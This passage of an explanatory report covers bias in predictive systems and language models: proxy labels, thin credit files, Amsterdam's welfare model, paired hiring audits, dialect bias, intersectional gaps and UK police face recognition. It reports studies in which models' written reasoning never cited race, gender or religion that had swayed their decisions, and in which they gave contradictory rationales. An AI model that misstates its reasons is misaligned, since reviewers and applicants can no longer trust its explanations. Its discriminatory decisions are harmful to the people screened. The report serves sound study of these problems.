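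Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule from this. A developer should check whether, among people who are alike on the other inputs, an input goes with a higher label but a lower real outcome, or the reverse. If so, leaving it out generally improves predictions of the real outcome. They tested this on the synthetic version of Obermeyer's data. One model predicted cost from all 150 inputs, while another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients.

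Police records contain no measure of offending comparable to the hospital records' measure of illness, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who reoffended for their second test, on 25,918 felony arrests. Whether the model should include neighbourhood depended on what they assumed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for such problems in the data using learning curves, which track how a model's performance changes with more training examples.

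### Samples that leave people out

Even accurate labels can produce a misleading model if the records include few people from some groups. An employer that rarely hired older people has few examples of older people doing well. Barocas and Selbst point out that this matters most when the signs of a good worker differ between groups. Suppose 950 of 1,000 past employees were young and 50 were older. A rule based on recent qualifications classifies 95% of the young employees correctly but only half of the older ones. The rule is still right about 93% of the time overall, so a training procedure that minimises total error may keep it rather than find a better one.

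A sample can also be unrepresentative because of how people entered it. Past investigations, for example, cover only the people whom somebody already suspected.

### Thinner records for some groups

A group can be well represented in a dataset and still have less informative records. Barocas and Selbst give the example of university reputation, which employers rely on because it costs nothing to check. Reputation is a poor measure of skill for capable applicants who could not attend a famous university, and members of some protected groups are more often in that position.

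Credit scores show how a lack of information can reduce a group's chances even if its members are no riskier. Suppose that half the applicants in each of two groups are safe borrowers, who repay 95% of the time, and half are risky ones, who repay 65% of the time. A lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 85%. Group A's credit files are detailed and classify 90% of applicants correctly. Group B's are sparse and classify only 60% correctly. The estimates are then:

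| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good file | 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92% | 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 65% = 83% |
| Bad file | 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 65% = 68% | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77% |

The lender approves half of group A and nobody from group B. Every estimate is calibrated. For example, the lender gives B's applicants with good files an 83% chance of repaying, and 83% of them repay. It rejects the safe borrowers in B because it cannot tell them from the risky ones.

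In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) looked for this effect in the US mortgage market, using credit reports for 50 million people. Lenders do not observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether those applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans. A widely used credit score was 7% to 9% less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. Accuracy here means how reliably the score ranks a person who will default as riskier than one who won't. Using a separate statistical model of lenders' decisions, they estimated that the standard deviation of the random error was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores.

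A poorly designed scoring model or sparse data could produce this result. Blattner and Nelson tested the first possibility by training separate models for each group and by giving minority applicants more weight in training. Neither helped much, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Differences in credit files, such as fewer past loans or a shorter history, explained about half of the accuracy gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no record of default, and Blattner and Nelson think it may partly reflect differences in how predictable default is.

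They then estimated what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone while the groups' real default risks stayed the same. The gap in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to lend to all along. These figures depend on assumptions in their model of lending, including that errors are normally distributed. Whether or not those assumptions hold, a better algorithm cannot make up for a thin credit file. The bank needs other evidence, such as a record of rent payments.

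### Why deleting the group variable fails

Developers often delete race or sex from the data and expect the disparity to disappear. Suppose that recruiters used to approve 20% of applicants from group A and 10% from group B, although the two groups were equally able. A developer trains a model on those decisions, and the only other information on file is where each applicant lives:

| | North | South |
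|---|---|---|
| Applicants from A | 760 | 40 |
| Applicants from B | 40 | 160 |
| Approved by past recruiters | 156 of 800 (19.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |

A model that uses group membership gives everyone in group A a score of 20% and everyone in group B a score of 10%. If the employer interviews applicants who score above 15%, everyone in A gets an interview and no one in B does. After the developer deletes the group variable, the model gives 19.5% to everyone in the North and 12% to everyone in the South. The employer then interviews the 95% of A and 20% of B who live in the North. The gap between the groups' interview rates falls only from 100 percentage points to 75, and 40 applicants from A no longer get interviews because they live in the South.

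In this example, where people live has no effect on their work and predicts approval only because it predicts group membership. The developer could delete that information too, but real applications also list schools, hobbies, job titles and dates, and a model can combine many weak clues about group membership into a strong one.

Some proxies are also relevant to the job, which makes them harder to deal with. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit. Evolv found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors, but left it out because US neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Other companies kept using commuting distance. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how relevant an input must be to justify using it, or how closely it can track a protected group before an employer should drop it.

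Deleting the group variable can even increase a disparity when the same fact means different things in different groups. In the career-break example, 80 of 800 men and 80 of 200 women have taken breaks. Suppose 40% of applicants with unbroken careers would do the job well. The same is true of women who took breaks, mostly to raise children, but only 10% of men who took breaks, mostly after being sacked, would do well. The employer interviews anyone with a score of at least 30%.

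A model that uses applicants' sex penalises career breaks only for men, so 90% of men and all the women get interviews. If the developer removes sex from the data, the model treats the 160 people with breaks as one group, 25% of whom would do well, and rejects them all. The men's interview rate is still 90%, but the women's falls to 60%. Of the 80 women who lose interviews, 32 would have done the job well. The employer could avoid this by asking why people took breaks. Treating men and women differently for the same break might also solve the statistical problem, but it can itself be direct discrimination.

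The practical importance of the group variable varies. Blattner and Nelson found that including it made credit scores only slightly more precise. In US medicine, there is a dispute about whether risk calculators should use race. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes an influential movement to remove it, partly because its use may worsen health inequities and partly because many people find it offensive. Opponents of the movement argue that doctors make better decisions when they use everything that predicts illness. One commentator, Briggs, largely grants this but replies that "race is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal". *What is the general Welfare?* objects that the movement has not explained why race being a social construct would make it unsuitable as a predictor. The Obermeyer study complicates the argument for using every predictor, because extra inputs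 are only sure to help if the label records what the doctor cares about.

### Where the threshold falls

The threshold can decide which group a model disadvantages. In the lending example, the lender required an 85% chance of repayment and approved half of A and none of B. If it lowered the requirement to 75%, it would still approve half of A but everyone in B, including those with bad files, whose estimated chance is 77%. Sparse records pull a group's estimates towards the average, which hurts the group when only the best applicants succeed and helps it when only the worst fail.

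A threshold also depends on the scores meaning what the developer thinks they mean, and they may not if the training sample differs from the people the model will score. Amsterdam had this problem, among others, with Smart Check, a model that looked for errors in welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam wanted a model that would help it investigate fewer welfare applicants and catch a higher share of faulty applications, without bias against vulnerable groups. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city hired consultants, tested the model for bias and asked a council of welfare recipients for its views. The council sharply criticised the project. Lighthouse examined the model with the newspaper Trouw and MIT Technology Review, which published Guo and Geiger's *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment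 to create fair welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse's technical findings are in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

None of Smart Check's 15 inputs was a protected characteristic, though its designers knew that some could act as proxies. The system was trained on past staff decisions about whether an application was worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation. Staff had marked more than half of the training examples as worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A score above 0.56 sent an application to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

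In the first version, the false positive rate was 44% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 26% for those with it. The city adjusted the training data to reduce this gap, most of which disappeared in tests. The city reported in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Between June and August 2023, the city used the adjusted model on all new applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model mostly led to more investigations, and it was barely better than staff at finding applications that deserved one. In November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

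Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, probably because the training sample had so many suspicious cases. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations, and a higher one would have reduced them. It does not explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse found no clear cause for that change.

### Disparities a model creates and disparities it reproduces

Barocas and Selbst sort discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough", which make mistakes that mainly affect one group, and those that are "too good", which accurately detect a difference that already exists. Hellman's applicant from a bad segregated school is an example of the second kind.

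A tool can reproduce part of a disparity and create the rest. Suppose unequal schooling means that 30% of group A and 20% of group B could do a job well, and that a tool advances 30% of A and 14% of B. A perfectly accurate tool would advance 30% of A and 20% of B, a gap of ten points. The actual gap is 16 points, so the tool has reproduced ten points of it and created the other six.

An employer can remove the six points by improving the tool, for instance with a better label or fuller records, and will usually get better workers as a result. Improving the tool will not remove the other ten. To reduce those, someone could train more people from B, or the employer could redesign the job so that it needs less schooling. The employer could also advance some applicants from B with weaker predicted performance, which means deciding who should bear the burden of bad schools. People who agree that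 the six points are a defect may disagree strongly about the ten.

Whether an algorithm reproduces a real difference between groups or creates a disparity depends on the purpose of the decision. In the Obermeyer study, Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. The algorithm reproduced that difference if the programme existed only to find expensive patients, but it created a disparity if the programme existed to help the sick, because it measured cost instead of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the purpose, but note that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to judge the algorithm by illness.

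Working out how much of a gap comes from the label also requires a measure of the real outcome independent of that label. The hospital had diagnoses and blood tests, but a police department usually has no comparable record of offences that led to no arrest. It may therefore be unable to tell how much of a gap in risk scores its patrols created.

### Models and the people they replace

Without a model, a person would usually make the decision, and that person may discriminate more. Barocas and Selbst warned about data mining but also thought it could reduce discrimination, because it can base decisions on firmer evidence and leave less room for individual prejudice. They noted that some recruiting tools look beyond famous universities for direct evidence of skill, and that these tools had made employers' workforces more diverse.

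The Obermeyer study contains some of the best evidence for this view. Doctors could see patients' records and depart from the algorithm, and the group they enrolled was 19.2% Black. If they had chosen the patients at each score level whom a new model predicted to be sickest, the figure would have been 26.9%. If the hospital had filled every place using the new model alone, it would have been 29.2%, and the enrolled patients would have accounted for 7.6% of the population's chronic conditions instead of 3.3%. These are simulations that ignore administrative reasons why some patients could not enrol, but the difference is large, and the new model did not use race as an input.

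Medical researchers have also built models to correct human judgement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses one that Pierson and colleagues designed to remedy disparities in the diagnosis of pain. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues list that work among studies that reduced racial inequality and improved accuracy by predicting the outcome of real interest instead of a convenient substitute. A model trained to copy doctors' past diagnoses would not have had this advantage over the doctors.

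Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, so it did not simply copy the caseworkers' nationality bias. The adjusted version looked fairer than the caseworkers in testing, but the city could not check whether this held during the pilot, because the model had replaced them completely. Continuing to send a random share of applications to caseworkers would have let the city compare the two on similar applicants.

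## Group differences in the behaviour of language models

Unlike Amsterdam's welfare model, a general-purpose language model can assess applicants without training on an organisation's past decisions, so the organisation avoids the risk of choosing a bad target label. But the model has learned from text that links groups of people with jobs, traits and ways of life, and those links can affect its answers even when an application doesn't mention any group.

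When an employer asks a language model whether to interview someone, the model calculates how likely "yes" and "no" are as the next word. The calculation uses everything in the application, including the applicant's name, college, way of writing and reasons for a year out of work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a single line to anonymous résumés, listing membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white, in the same cities and of broadly similar standing. The models recommended interviews more often for applicants from the historically Black colleges.

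Karvonen and Marks had separately found a pattern in the models' internal calculations that distinguishes Black from white applicants. Neutralising it also shrank the gap between the colleges, which suggests that the models had linked the colleges to race, although a college's name carries other information too. Deleting applicants' names therefore removes only one cue to race. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites studies that identified ethnicity from subtler cultural markers in anonymised résumés.

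### The paired test

Researchers usually measure these effects with a paired test. They write two versions of an application that differ in only one cue, such as the name, and compare the model's average answers over many pairs. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings. The two applicants had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In the remaining 1,396, it accepted only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. The gap in selection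 rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points.

Nobody could detect that gap from one conversation. About 94% of the pairs show no difference, and nearly a third of the rest favour the Black-named applicant. A real applicant has even less evidence, because she gets only one answer to one version of her résumé.

Even a single pair with different answers proves little. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) cites evidence that reformatting a résumé can move a candidate's ranking about as much as changing the name. Some models also give different answers to the same question. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), ten models each assessed the same 352 emergency patients five times. Seven gave every patient the same answer all five times, but one did so for fewer than 4% of patients. Auditors need enough pairs for this variation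 to average out, and several names per group, because any one name may have associations of its own.

The same method works for chatbots. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* compared answers to users with different names across 66 tasks and six models. It acknowledges that many users never give a name and that other information about them probably matters too.

### Hiring tests published in 2026

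Most of the recent tests have found either no gap or a preference for Black and female applicants. Of the 13 models in Gao and colleagues' audit that came out in 2024 or later, none significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Two more did so by margins that could be due to chance, given that the audit tested 14 models, and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models with results on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

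Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for the earlier generation is thin, since GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 that they tested. The newest model they tested dates from April 2026, so the results may not hold for models that employers adopted later that year.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference in a Japanese setting. All five models gave female-named candidates higher average scores than identical male-named ones, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

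The preference seems to come largely from post-training, in which developers take a model that has only learned to continue text and train it to follow instructions and human norms. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, explicitly stating each candidate's group. Post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. These differences are relative, so if the models selected 20% of men, they would select 22.6% of women.

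Wang and colleagues could compare ten models before and after post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large and the disability penalty two and a half times as large, partly because the earlier versions responded very little to anything in an application. Post-training also made qualifications count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much, so relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew modestly and the disability penalty shrank.

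The disability penalty may reflect what developers put in the training data. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. Examples arguing for equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race. This is a correlation in one model family, so it does not show that the training data caused the penalty. The penalty is much smaller than in past experiments with human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses.

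There is less evidence on age. Before post-training, five of the ten models in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) disfavoured applicants over 40, and the other five showed no significant effect. Post-training moved the models' decisions towards Black and female candidates in this study too.

Two other studies from 2026 do not fit the pattern. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The versions also differed in wording, with men described in terms like "decisive" and women in terms like "empathetic", so the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés, using four of the models. Male-coded wording raised the estimate every time. With the wording fixed,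 a male name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, they raised it significantly in only one model.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) varied names associated with race and ethnicity, as well as Indian surnames associated with caste, and found little or no effect in four models. However, it used only 210 résumés, which may be too few to detect gaps of a point or two.

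### Earlier findings and why they differ

In 2024, the best-known evidence showed models favouring white and male applicants. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. A recruiter's search tool can use such a model to find the résumés closest to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan added names to 554 résumés and selected the closest 10% for each of 571 job descriptions. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%.

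Those percentages count tests, so they do not measure the size of the gaps. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, later used the same data to compare how one of the models selected white and Black men's résumés. When they selected the top 50, the lower selection rate averaged 76% of the higher. In about a fifth of cases it was less than two-thirds of the higher rate, roughly the point at which a gap among 50 selections becomes statistically significant.

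The result also depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. For the main test, they used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have responded partly to how rare a name was. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the models, but it makes little difference to an applicant who ranks lower because Black names are rarer in the text.

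In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found the opposite preference in models that answer questions, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps were close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture to the prompt, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, and gaps in some other settings reached 12 points. Women also had an advantage, though generally a smaller one. Removing the description's praise of diversity made little difference.

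The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| Study | Type of model | How the application signalled the group | What the model produced | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Embedding | Names | Similarity ranking | White, male |
| Karvonen and Marks | Question-answering | Names, colleges | Interview decision | Black, female |
| Gao and colleagues | Question-answering | Names | Interview decision | White, male in the 2023 model; Black, female or neither in later ones |
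| Wang and colleagues | Before and after post-training | Group stated outright | Hiring decision | Black, female, non-disabled |
| Keita and colleagues | Question-answering, older | Names, pronouns, wording | Salary estimate | Male |
| Roy and colleagues | Question-answering | Names | Scores, decisions, comparisons | Little or no difference |

Developers train question-answering models to avoid prejudice, and a request to choose between applicants clearly calls for this, whereas they train embedding models mostly to match related texts. Men earn more on average, and a model can reproduce that fact in its salary estimates while still favouring women for interviews. These explanations are plausible, but no study has yet varied all the factors together, so it is too general to say that language models favour either women or men.

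Gao and colleagues object to a preference in either direction, because a screener should treat equally qualified people equally. One could defend favouring Black applicants as a way to offset discrimination by human employers, who gave them 32% fewer positive responses in the experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, but an applicant who loses an interview as a result may never have benefited from that discrimination. An employer that adopts a model without testing it is also not deliberately correcting for that discrimination.

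A model's explanations do not reliably reveal the preference. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender had changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in loan decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave them a minority religion. When the decision changed, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one case, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one version of the application, but said in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

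### Dialect and hidden associations

A model that favours Black applicants' names may still penalise the way some Black people write. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave models text in African American English or Standard American English. They then asked the models for a trait or an occupation to complete a sentence about the writer, such as "A person who says this tends to be". Other prompts named the person's race directly.

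*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models described Black people comparatively positively when a prompt named them, but negatively when only the dialect suggested race. The contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Keita and colleagues note that the models also suggested less prestigious jobs in response to the dialect. These models are now old, but newer research still finds dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested tweets with the same meaning in both dialects and found more bias when a model compared the two directly. A test that scores each text alone can therefore underestimate the bias in a tool that ranks applicants against each other.

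Unlike a name or a college, dialect changes the writing itself, and a model may treat unfamiliar grammar as poor English. Arcuschin and colleagues found that formal writing affected some models' decisions. Training can add to the effect. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that filters remove much African American English from training data, leaving it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, also tend to give African American English lower scores than other varieties of English.

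Another line of research looks for associations that models do not express openly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. A model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers instead prompted it to write one of two group names after each word in a list. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no association. For example, if 75% of the words a model assigns to "white" are pleasant, and 25% of those it assigns to "black" are, the score is 0.5.

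Bai and colleagues found associations involving race and gender even in models that passed tests for explicit bias. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a further finding, that the associations helped predict the models' decisions. It is less clear what the associations mean, because researchers still dispute what the association test measures in people, as *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. When a model must pick a group for every word, its answers may show that it has learned a stereotype but not that it would act on one, so paired tests of decisions are better evidence of harm.

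### Medical recommendations

Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a paired test with 1,000 emergency cases. They presented each case in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients than for middle- or low-income patients.

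Unneeded care can harm patients, as can missed care. An unnecessary procedure carries risks, a needless psychiatric referral can be insulting, and a poorer patient who misses a scan may go undiagnosed. Some differences in care could have a medical reason. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* counts a change as potential bias only if the patient detail that caused it has no clinical justification. A recent hospital stay might reasonably affect a patient's urgency, but race or housing should not unless it changes the severity of the condition or the available history. Clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences Omar and colleagues found.

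The pattern also varies by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but estimated that women needed less pain medication.

### From a model to a product

These hiring studies tested models with the researchers' own prompts, not a commercial product such as Workday's screening software, which applicants are suing over. Developers' own tests often resemble hiring even less. Anthropic's bias evaluations for one 2026 model include political even-handedness and a standard set of questions about stereotypes. Good results on either are weak evidence of how the model will rank applicants for an accounting job.

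Roy and colleagues argue that an organisation should test the whole configured system, including its prompts, screening rules and answer format. In their experiment, numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did. When a model compared two résumés, their order affected which one it chose. Listing applicants alphabetically could therefore create a disparity between groups whose surnames tend to start with different letters, even if the names themselves did not affect the model's choice.

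A product may also combine models with different biases. Suppose an embedding model shortlists applicants from group B at 76% of the rate for group A. A second model then picks shortlisted applicants from B 9% more often than those from A. Overall, applicants from B are selected at 0.76 × 1.09, or about 83%, of the rate for A. Testing only the second model would give the false impression that the product favours B.

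Paired tests are also limited because they hold constant many of the things that differ between real groups. A model that ignored names would pass a paired test on men's and women's names, but it could still reject women more often by marking applicants down for career breaks. The employer could discover this only by comparing the selection rates of its actual male and female applicants.

Human reviewers might correct a language model's biased recommendations or be influenced by them. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which such recommendations altered reviewers' decisions. An employer that relies on its recruiters as a safeguard therefore needs to compare their decisions with and without the model's advice.

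## Why averages hide harm to small and overlapping groups

An employer might compare the selection rates of its male and female applicants, then those of its Black and white applicants, and find no gap in either comparison even though its tool rejects every Black woman. A made-up example shows how this can happen. A system receives 400 applications, 100 from each combination of sex and colour. It approves all the blue men and green women and rejects everyone else:

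| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Green | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can select men and women at the same rate, and blue and green people at the same rate, while never selecting blue women or green men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the same example with race and gender in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They call the pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favour one party, and report similar fairness violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

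Correcting bias one characteristic at a time can hide harm to overlapping groups. An employer can raise its selection rates for women and for Black people by choosing more white women and more Black men, without choosing more Black women. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments in which common methods for reducing bias often met their targets for each single characteristic but left substantial gaps for combinations of characteristics.

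An average can also hide a sub-group simply because the sub-group is small, like the 50 older people among 1,000 past employees in the earlier hiring example.

### Crenshaw on race and sex

The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, described this problem in US discrimination law long before employers used AI. In one case she discusses, Black women sued General Motors over layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964 and laid off its newest workers first, so the Black women it had hired after 1970 all lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, though all of them were white. The court also refused to let the plaintiffs combine a race claim with a sex claim.

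In another case, a court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at a helicopter company, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She then had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone, and there were very few of them.

Crenshaw blames a "single-axis framework" that treats race and sex as separate categories. Courts using it tend to think of race discrimination as happening to Black men and sex discrimination as happening to white women.

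Her account covers more than the pattern in the coloured example. Black women may face the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both at once, or a kind that neither group faces. Suppose a tool selects 20% of white men, 16% of white women, 16% of Black men and 12% of Black women. If the four groups are equally large, the gap between men and women is four percentage points, and so is the gap between white and Black applicants. Neither comparison shows that Black women trail white men by eight points. In the coloured example, the separate comparisons show nothing, because the whole effect depends on the combination.

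### Face recognition tests

Testers can measure such effects unusually well in face recognition, because they can photograph volunteers of known age, sex and ethnicity and count the errors for each combination. The best-known early study, Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's product misclassified about 12% of people overall, but 0.3% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. That software is long out of date, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* credits the study with prompting NIST to start measuring differences between groups.

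NIST tests software that judges whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, it found that the rate of false positives, where the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches often varied too, but by a factor of less than three. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a web page with results for many algorithms, now lists each one's best and worst false positive rates across 50 combinations of region of birth, age group and sex. Readers can therefore see a bad result for, say, East African women over 65, even if the algorithm's average is good. NIST last updated these results in March 2025.

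In December 2025 the UK government published a test that shows how much a combination of traits can matter. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec software that British police use to compare images of unknown people, such as CCTV stills, with custody photographs. Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month on about 19 million photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

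The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, which were divided equally between six combinations of sex and ethnicity. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer had no photograph in the database, so any match was false. The software scores how similar two faces are and returns only matches above a threshold. It found 99% of true matches at a threshold of 0.8. At 0.9, it returned no false matches but found only 92% of true ones.

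| | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | True matches found, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| Women | 3.8% | 92.9% |
| Men | 1.5% | 90.8% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
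| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The false match rate of 5.5% for Black volunteers is far from the rate for either sex. Black men had a rate of 0.4%, well below the average for all volunteers, while Black women had a rate of 9.9%. Only 60 Black women took part, so their true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% is nearly twice the average for all volunteers.

The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who looks like the person in the search photograph, usually someone of the same sex and ethnicity, who could become a suspect. The laboratory estimated whom the software would wrongly rank first at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. Black women accounted for only about 1% of the arrests but would make up 9% of the people wrongly ranked first, while white men accounted for 69% of the arrests but would make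 up 29%. These shares depend heavily on whom the police search for. If police searched for all six groups equally often, Black women's share would be 37%. The figures would also be different for the real database, which is not divided equally between the groups.

A stricter threshold removes the false matches, but police lose leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces complained about a stricter threshold and got it overturned. That threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%, according to an extract from the story on the news site Briefly. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* acknowledges that ministers had known of the bias since October 2024. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later and called this disappointing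 in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the new software made no errors for any tested group. Outside that range, gaps between groups returned. At one very strict threshold, for example, the software found 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. Most of the test photographs were also of good quality, whereas police often have only a blurred image.

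It is unclear how far the replacement has spread. A committee of the UK Parliament has asked the government whether forces outside a pilot still use the old software. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office relies on officers to check every match, but the inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence.

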